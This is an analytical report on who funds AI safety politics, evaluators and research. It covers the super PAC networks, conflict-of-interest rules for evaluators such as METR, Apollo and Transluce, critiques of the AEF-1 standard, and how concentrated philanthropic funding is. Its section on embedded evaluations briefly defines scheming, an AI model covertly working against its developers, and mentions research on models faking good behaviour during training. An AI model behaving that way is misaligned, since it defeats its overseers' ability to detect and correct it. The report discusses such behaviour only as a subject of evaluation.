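The claim that donors pay for the message is true of campaign advertising, on which both sides spend heavily, mostly through super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, that can keep its donors secret. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name, and the public usually can't find out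 who gave the nonprofit the money.

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network, launched in August 2025 to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it sees as holding the industry back. Its official filing for the rest of that year, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.1 million in contributions: $25 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna; and $100,000 from Perplex AI, a company linked to the AI search firm Perplexity. One firm and one couple supplied 99.8% of the money, a concentration at least as high as any critics have found among the donors who fear AI.

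Public First, the rival network, supports stronger AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the gift to influence federal elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for its other work and send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs.

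Citation Needed's pages *Leading the Future* and *Public First* track the FEC filings and allow a rough comparison. The figures for Leading the Future run to early December 2026, and those for Public First run to 22 October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m | Anthropic, $20m to the nonprofit; six Anthropic employees, $3.2m to the super PACs |
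| Raised by super PACs | $80.8m | $12.9m, apparently without some transfers from the nonprofit |
| Spent on elections | $37.6m | $23.3m |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2m against him | $13.2m for him |
| Nonprofit that can hide its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that the two networks put 42% of their primary spending into that race. The side that wanted more regulation lost despite spending more than the other side.

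Neither network fully discloses its funding. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), but Anthropic is its only publicly known donor. In spring 2026, the AI newsletter Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had reached Public First's super PACs. Transformer considered this awkward for a group whose top AI policy issue is transparency, and judged Leading the Future, which then named all its super PAC donors, to be more open.

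By autumn that comparison looked less favourable to Leading the Future. The Intercept found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network's own claims are also hard to check. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $59 million more than Citation Needed found in filings by the network's super PACs eight months later. Some of the difference may be pledges that never arrived, and some may have gone to Build American AI.

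The balance between the two sides has also shifted. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. Meanwhile, new pro-safety groups were raising money, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047.

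Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both networks' funding as AI industry money and puts the total from companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. That label is reasonable for Anthropic's gift and its employees' donations, since the company and its staff have a stake in how the government regulates AI. It fits some of Public First's other donors less well. The largest individual donor the network had disclosed by spring 2026 was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending.

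## The view that published rules can manage the ties

Evaluators such as METR and Transluce acknowledge ties to AI companies or their employees. They argue that useful testing needs access and rare expertise, which are hard to get without such ties. In their view, an evaluator should therefore avoid the worst ties, disclose the rest, and keep people with serious conflicts away from the work. The AI Evaluator Forum wrote part of this approach into its AEF-1 standard, and several evaluators have published their own policies.

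### Why evaluators accept some ties

An evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous ability that a longer test would have revealed, or overrate a danger because it never saw the safeguards around the finished product. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, therefore tries to examine versions as close as possible to the ones a developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Nobody can buy such a version before release, so SecureBio needs the developer's cooperation.

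Studying how the company behaves requires still more cooperation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

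Relying on experts has a similar drawback. Frontier companies want to hire the same researchers as METR does and can usually pay more, so some of METR's staff will get offers from the companies they study.

The need for access is a good defence of some ties but not all. An evaluator needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, but it doesn't need to take donations from the company's employees or keep someone on the team who is discussing a job there. Evaluators may have other reasons to accept those ties, usually money or a shortage of staff.

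### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators largely wrote AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 with Conrad Stosz as first author and Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the others. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Foster works at METR and Nedungadi at SecureBio. People who do this work know best what can go wrong in it, but they have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet.

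*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees the most general AI models, endorsed the standard's key provisions. The Office also has a small contract with METR for technical assistance, so its endorsement is not completely independent.

An evaluator applies AEF-1 to one evaluation at a time and can publish the completed checklist with its report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions as access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. The evaluator should at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

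Several clauses deal with ties to the company.

Under section 2.2, the evaluator must be able to state that "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model is under test. An evaluator presumably could not state this if that company could dismiss its director.

A company can pay an evaluator without financially controlling it. Transluce designed its conflict policy to be consistent with AEF-1, and that policy allows paid evaluations as long as Transluce and the company both disclose the payment, so a disclosed fee for a single job is acceptable. An evaluator that got nearly all of its income from one company would be a harder case, because the sentence on control doesn't specify what percentage of income from one client amounts to control.

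Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict of interest policy that covers its independent evaluations. METR and Transluce both have one, but they differ on whether to accept money from company employees, so the requirement evidently leaves much of the policy's content up to the evaluator.

Section 2.4 has the broadest wording, requiring the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Of the narrower items that follow, Item 3 covers equity, including any stake in the evaluator held by a competitor of the company under test. Item 5 covers anyone who works for the company or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation, and the checklist repeats this item.

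An evaluator could therefore truthfully answer "No" to the question about employment and still have a conflict to disclose under the broad wording. The main thing to look for in the cases that critics raise is whether evaluators disclose such conflicts. Section 2.4 also doesn't require recusal, which has to come from the evaluator's own policy.

### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

AEF-1 is mainly a standard for evaluators, while the open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September 2026 is mostly about what companies should do when they let evaluators work inside them. The heads of several frontier companies had just called for such arrangements. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had complained that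 AI companies grade themselves.

The letter lists five conditions:

- Companies should use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that keep full editorial control, and that have no "other significant commercial business" with them. No payment or reward should depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
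- Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. A company may redact material only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators also need funding that would continue after such findings.
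- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including to systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff.

The last condition partly conflicts with the first. An evaluator that shares the company's offices and systems will probably learn more, but its staff will also make friends there, and it will have more access to lose. The ban on retaliation is supposed to protect the evaluator, but it would be easiest to enforce if the company sued and much harder if the company quietly chose another evaluator the next year.

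Some signatories also have an interest in the proposal. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, runs Transluce, and the letter asks companies to give organisations like his more access and more secure funding. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, but the letter lists their affiliations, so readers can take these interests into account. The letter also concedes that its conditions are "not comprehensive" and that far more work is needed.

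### Three ways to fund an evaluator

The evaluators themselves disagree about money.

METR has the strictest rule, since it refuses money from both AI companies and frontier company employees. In an earlier appeal, apparently from 2025, METR was open to donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as employees' money stayed below half of its funding. METR's funding pages don't date the change, but the donation page that states the ban also mentions a report from May 2026, so the ban was in place by the second half of that year and may be older.

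The ban makes it harder for METR to raise the money it needs to compete with AI companies for staff, because those companies' employees are among the richest people who care about AI safety. METR relies instead on foundations, pooled funds and other individual donors.

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. Its statement *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and more established industries, and that Apollo should generally get the market rate until a better mechanism exists. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under test.

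Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, the findings can affect its chance of earning future fees. Suppose a company pays $200,000 for each evaluation, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of another contract from 80% to 50%. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $60,000 on average. These figures are invented, but any supplier that hopes for repeat business has the same problem. But an evaluator that relies on fees has less need to please donors who are worried about AI. Apollo's funding model is therefore less open than METR's to the complaint that such donors pay for alarming results.

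Apollo Research has changed its legal form since it published these norms. In January 2026, it announced that it would leave its nonprofit sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has a declared public purpose and can sell shares to investors. The norms rule out investment from the companies Apollo evaluates, but not from those companies' investors.

Transluce accepts donations from company employees and publishes the share of its revenue they supply. If a damaging report about Anthropic led all of its employees to stop giving, Transluce would lose a source that supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025. The risk is smaller if that money came from three hundred small donors, who are unlikely to all stop at once, than if it came from one large donor, but the policy gives only percentages.

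Transluce also promises to disclose details with each evaluation, including whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. It reports any free computing credits it used. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. Its definition of a company employee is narrow, however, covering only people who worked for the company when they gave. A donation from someone who left Anthropic last year with a large shareholding would not count towards the published share.

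| Evaluator | Rule on money | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment from AI companies and no donations from frontier company employees | A harsh report costs no fees and no employee donations | METR still needs the companies for access and free tokens, and its donors for money |
| Apollo Research | A market fee that never depends on results, and no other grants or investments from the company | The fee for the job is the same whatever Apollo finds, and donors matter less | An unhappy company can hire someone else next time |
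| Transluce | Employee donations allowed, with the share published, and no editorial control for funders | Funders can't change a report, and readers know how much company employees give | Employees can stop giving after a harsh report |

METR's rule gives companies and their staff the least financial influence. Transluce's disclosures are unusually informative, but disclosing a dependence doesn't reduce it. Apollo and Transluce also offer software to customers, and if a frontier company became a major customer, that new tie might break the letter's condition on other commercial business.

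Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fourth model, in which frontier companies would pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum as the starting point. An evaluator would then not depend on a fee from the company it criticised. But all the money would still come from the industry, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Much would depend on who decided which evaluators got paid.

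### METR's reasonable-outsider test

No list of forbidden ties can be complete, so METR also asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment less. If so, METR tries to reduce the conflict, for instance by moving the person to other work. It has committed to disclosing any remaining conflict in its reports.

Suppose an evaluator's former flatmate now works at the company being evaluated. Few outsiders would trust the report less if the flatmate runs the payroll, but many would if she leads the team that wrote the company's safety case. A rule about former flatmates would treat both cases the same, whereas METR's test can distinguish them.

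The weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think. They work in a field where almost everyone knows someone at a frontier company, so they may find such ties more normal than an outsider would. METR could reduce this problem by asking outsiders about its harder cases.

### Bak-Coleman's critique of AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in November 2026, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. This did not reassure him, and on 3 December he published a list of what he considers loopholes in the standard. The referral to AEF-1 is the only response from the Forum's side that he describes.

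Bak-Coleman complains that the document, at about 19 pages and 39 references, doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all the references are about AI, and around a third are to the authors' own work. He imagines an evaluator called Andy, who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says "no specific prompt" in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of Andy's conflicts.

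Andy would still have to disclose his potential conflicts of interest under section 2.4. The Forum could also fairly say that AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions and requires each evaluator to have its own policy. But checklists are useful partly because people forget things or would rather not mention them, so a missing question is a real fault.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

The employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. It sets no cooling-off period and doesn't mention job offers or past consulting. Scientific journals usually require disclosure of ties from the past several years. Bak-Coleman's criticism is right about the wording, and he cites three real cases.

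Two of the ties are Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR and Luke Hewitt's consulting for OpenAI before he co-wrote Transluce's mental health report. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI in the AEF-1 checklist for METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. Neither man was working for OpenAI when he helped to evaluate it, so "No" would have been an accurate answer in both cases. The Forum's letter links to METR's report and Transluce's evaluation as early examples of AEF-1 adoption.

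The third case is the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic while assessing it. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, but also disclosed the talks. Readers learned about the conflict because METR was open about it; the checklist alone would not have revealed it.

Disclosure was still a weak remedy in this case. A reader who knows about the job talks will want to check the reasoning more carefully, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Recusal would have been better if METR could spare the person, especially if the talks began early or the person had a large part in the conclusions. A question about current or expected job talks would at least have made the decision about recusal explicit.

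#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking that clause. Such an evaluator would have a reason to be too harsh. American heart associations deal with a similar problem in their treatment guidelines by counting ties to makers of competing products. A panel member with such a tie can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

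Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, the OpenAI assessor in which Anthropic invested. If Anthropic still has its stake, item 3 of section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose it in any evaluation under AEF-1, but section 2.2 would not prevent Goodfire from doing the evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Minority investors often have little control.

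The Forum's letter partly closes this gap by saying that frontier companies in general should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, which would rule out a competitor as well as the company under test. A small stake like the one Anthropic may hold would probably still be allowed. Disclosure seems a reasonable remedy for such a stake, because readers can then judge whether a criticism of OpenAI seems unfair.

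#### Relatives and friends

Among family members, AEF-1 appears to address only the shares of spouses, spousal equivalents and dependants, and Andy's sister is none of these. Transluce's recusal rule covers the same relatives, so it would not automatically exclude someone whose brother owned a large part of OpenAI. However, Transluce also asks staff to report potential conflicts more generally.

Jobs can create conflicts of interest even when no shares are involved. If Paul Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while his wife was investigating OpenAI for METR, questions about shares and her own employment would not have revealed his seat, but METR's outsider test almost certainly would have.

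Friendship is harder to regulate because people disagree about who is a friend. The auditors' standard that Gyges cites is easier to apply, because an evaluator could ask staff whom they have lived with or dated without asking them to list every friend.

#### Donors with shares

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, the father who invests in the AI company also runs the charity that funds the evaluator. A real example is SaferAI, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic.

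None of the three funding models fully deals with this. METR refuses money from company employees, but that rule doesn't cover investors or former employees who hold shares. Transluce's published percentages leave out the same people. Apollo's norms cover money from the companies themselves. AEF-1 could close most of the gap by adding a question about whether any major donor to the evaluator holds a significant stake in the company under test or a competitor. Donors might refuse to answer, but the evaluator could report the refusal.

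#### Future access

Andy also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this pressure. A better question on the checklist would not help much here, because every evaluator that wants to test the next model would have to answer "Yes". Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Adan and colleagues criticise AEF-1 for a different reason. They argue that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access, and leaves open who can get that access and on what terms. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes that they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. In one of the joint exercises, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud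 and phishing, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves.

That finding is partly a matter of definition, because Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can keep working without permission from whoever supplies the infrastructure. The definition is still useful for METR and its peers, which are much richer than most of the African projects but would also have to stop some of their work if a company withdrew its cooperation. An evaluator can disclose that dependence, but only the companies or the law can guarantee that it will get access again after a critical report.

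## How concentrated the funding is

Critics of the evaluators and critics of the donors both say that a few people pay for most AI safety work. They are right about philanthropic money, since Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of it in 2025 and will probably provide more than half in 2026. These figures exclude spending by companies, governments and universities. Much of the new money comes from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies.

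### The main funders

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a small funder that lets people post grant proposals publicly. It last updated the bulletin on 1 November and describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The table adds each funder's share of the total.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72.2% | $1,000m | 54.0% |
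| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 10.6% | $200m | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5.3% | $100m | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100m | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 6.2% | $64m | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 2.6% | $40m | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 1.8% | $20m | 1.1% |
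| Four smaller funders | $7m | 1.3% | $33m | 1.8% |
| Total | $566m | | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving's own figures are broadly similar. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher, perhaps because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

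Coefficient's total for 2026 includes multi-year grants, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, so some of the money will reach grantees in later years. The public can't yet see where most of the total is going. By mid-October, Coefficient's grant lists showed only about $287 million for 2026, and they left out its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

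The figures in the next two rows are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has not published a list of its grants in this area, and the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Longview advises wealthy donors and mostly recommends grants for them to make. Its $200 million figure comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down, and an earlier edition of the bulletin listed $350 million.

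### Calculating the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They express each firm's market share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. For AI safety funders in 2025, the calculation is:

72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + 2.6² + 1.8² + 1.1² + 0.2² ≈ 5,400

The expected figures for 2026 give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,300. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so AI safety funding is far above that level in both 2025 and 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is fewer than two for 2025 and about three for 2026.

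Changing the doubtful entries doesn't alter this much. Using Coefficient's own figure for 2025 lowers its share to 69% and the index to about 5,000. For 2026, leaving out the OpenAI Foundation raises Coefficient's share to 62%, while using the older estimate for Longview lowers it to 50%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower share, 30 to 40% of all tracked funding since 2017. But it counts only $336 million from Coefficient over that period, less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone.

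Regranting, in which one funder passes money to another, makes the field look more diverse than it is. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants, $25.6 million over three years, so some of the same dollars may appear in both rows. SFF was for years the fund of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He also tentatively promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient is already so large that counting those two sums and all of BlueDot's grants as its money raises the top share for 2026 only from 54% to 56%, and the index to about 3,500.

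### What the figures leave out

The table's biggest omission is probably the companies' own safety teams. It also leaves out government institutes, ordinary university grants and most gifts of computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, the pledge would rank seventh in the table for 2026.

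If companies, governments and universities together spent as much as the philanthropists, Coefficient's share of the total would fall to 27%. Nobody has a reliable figure for that spending, and the categories overlap. For example, the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called.

Many independent groups need Coefficient's money, unlike safety researchers at Google DeepMind. In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that infrastructure like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". The philanthropic share is therefore more relevant for judging the independence of outside critics and evaluators.

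### How a large funder shapes a field

A funder can influence research just by saying what it would like to fund. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including experiments on models that fake good behaviour during training. It set a high bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, and encouraged applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. The call stated, more frankly than most funders do, that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. But researchers who wanted to work in the three discouraged areas had few other places to ask for a large grant.

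Coefficient has since begun to create its own grantees. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from May 2026, describes how Coefficient's staff identify a gap, find a founder and help to set up the organisation. The post's examples of projects the field needs include more specialised third-party auditors and a scorecard for AI companies. Some of the people who judge AI companies in future will therefore have jobs that Coefficient decided should exist. Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator.

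Depending on one funder can make it financially risky to disagree with them. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, while its expenses in 2024 were $2.9 million. The tax filing doesn't explain the drop, and nothing suggests that a funder was punishing Redwood. Charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year, which alone could explain the drop. Coefficient later gave Redwood $36 million, and then more than $70 million over two years. Still, an organisation with finances like these would have to think hard before criticising its main donor.

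Having several funders doesn't always remove this dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of the AI safety laboratory FAR.AI and describes its funding as diverse. A copy of Coefficient's grant record at Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a single three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI, made in September 2025. If FAR.AI's total includes all of that grant, Coefficient provided up to 95% of the money.

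A smaller funder can also withdraw support because of what a grantee says. In October 2026, SFF cancelled the rest of a grant to a researcher after finding some of the researcher's public statements objectionable. SFF did not publish the statements with its decision, so readers can't judge whether cancelling the grant was reasonable.

Rejections matter beyond the grant itself, because other donors may conclude, often wrongly, that the experts found a problem. In a comment on the hiring post, a Coefficient grantmaker said a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted other donors, because it fell just below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient had no time to look at it again. Outsiders can't tell these cases from ones where Coefficient judged the work to be bad. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient share its reasons with SFF, which would help SFF but might also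 lead the two funders to make the same mistakes.

Some rejected applicants blame the structure of the field's funding. The founder of Coordinal Research, whose $1 million request Coefficient declined, described the field as having "effectively one big funder". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Rejected applicants have an obvious interest in such explanations, and a refusal alone doesn't show why it was made. But if the field had several large funders, Elmore could test her theory by applying to the others.

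### One large funder or two

The main argument for a second large funder is that it could correct the first one's mistakes. Suppose a funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects. If a second funder with the same error rate judged them independently, only 9% would get nothing. If it hired people with the same training and friends, the figure would stay much closer to 30%. Splitting Coefficient into two equal halves would cut the Herfindahl index for 2026 from 3,300 to about 1,800, but this would achieve little if both halves judged projects the same way.

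*Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post for Manifund, describes how four people with Manifund budgets gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient's $160 million. Manifund has an interest in telling this story and picked it from many grants, but the case does show small funders finding a group before the largest funder backed it on a large scale.

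A harmful project is also more likely to find a backer when there are more funders. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two independent funders and 65% with ten. This favours a few large funders over many small ones, and gives funders a reason to share their assessments. It is a weak argument for having only one funder, because nobody could then stop that funder from approving a harmful project.

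Coefficient's defenders reply that good grantmakers are scarce. According to its hiring post, Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and it often hires fewer people than it planned. A new foundation might just take staff from Coefficient. But the commenter who had asked about funding gaps, and who sometimes helps SFF choose grants, pointed out that SFF temporarily hires people with less experience and moves millions of dollars within a month or two. Either SFF's grants are worse than they look, or grantmaking is easier than Coefficient thinks. The grantmaker replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, which takes much less time than finding founders for new projects.

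Defenders can also point to the dozen other funders in the table, whose combined giving should rise from $157 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026. Coefficient has itself asked for more funders and conceded that it holds a concentrated share of the field. But according to the hiring post, Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, some with billions to give. If those donors follow its advice, Coefficient influences more of the funding than its own 54% share.

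The field once had another rich donor. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was promising grants to many AI safety groups. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November because of fraud. Grantees lost money they had counted on, and some had to return money they had already received. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants. A second funder therefore protects the field from the failure of the first only if its own money is sound. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

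### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, together funded SFF's entire main round in 2026. They and Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, account for about 58% of the expected philanthropic total for 2026, including Coefficient's money and their tentative pledges to Lightcone Commons. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the share from donors with a past or present stake in a frontier AI company to about 72%.

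AI profits don't pay for all of this funding. Moskovitz and Tuna's giving comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and would continue if Anthropic failed. The OpenAI Foundation's giving depends far more directly on OpenAI's value. Its arrival makes the funding less concentrated but ties more of it to the AI industry.

Moskovitz appears to have given away only part of his Anthropic stake. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* describes the $500 million in shares that went to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 as a portion of his holding, which it estimates at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so a holding of that size would be worth roughly $8 billion to $24 billion. The estimate is rough, but Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that also valued his investment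 in the billions when Anthropic went public on 19 November. So he may still have a large personal stake, although he promised in 2023 to put the returns into philanthropy.

He was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, and has said publicly that he worries Anthropic and AI as a whole are advancing too fast for society to control. A slowdown would probably make his shares less valuable, which is evidence against the idea that he supports safety work to raise their price. Readers still need to know that he owns them.

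In October 2026 Coefficient announced a stricter policy for new investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) will give any equity from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies. This goes further than disclosure because it removes the stake, but it would not necessarily cover shares that Moskovitz owns personally.

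Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, worth $124 million, and became a board observer. He relies instead on part-time recommenders to assess SFF's applications. Twelve did so in 2026, two of them anonymously, so outsiders can't check those two for ties to AI companies. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which would probably hurt Anthropic's business. Like Moskovitz's worries, they suggest that an investor's views can conflict with his financial interests.

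Anthropic's founders and employees could soon become the largest donors. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated in early 2026 that this would be $37.8 billion if Anthropic were worth $380 billion. At the June valuation, it would be nearly $100 billion, assuming the founders' percentage stakes haven't shrunk. The pledges aren't legally binding and don't specify recipients. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review Anthropic. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the research institute MIRI had no published policy on donations from frontier company employees.

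TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that money for examining AI companies will increasingly rise and fall with those companies' share prices, and that it would run out just when scrutiny was most needed. The first claim is sound for future donors, though not yet for Coefficient. The second depends on why prices fall. The need for scrutiny would be greater after an AI accident, but it might be smaller if AI progress had stalled.

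Smith cites an estimate of $370 billion for the philanthropic assets from Anthropic and OpenAI. If donors spent 10% of that a year and gave a twentieth of the spending to AI safety, they would match the field's expected funding for 2026. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. If they give mainly through Coefficient, the new wealth could make the funding more concentrated again. By contrast, the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, says that none dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

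### Company money for outside research

Companies also pay for outside research directly. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That was about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. The fund typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million for research on how to make AI systems follow human intentions. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

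OpenAI states that its money only lets the fund support more of the projects that experts have already reviewed, and does not influence how the fund selects projects. This is better than a direct grant from OpenAI because a government body stands between the company and the researcher, who need not please OpenAI to get paid. Some pressure remains, since the institute may want OpenAI to contribute again, and the fund would otherwise have to find a fifth of its money elsewhere.

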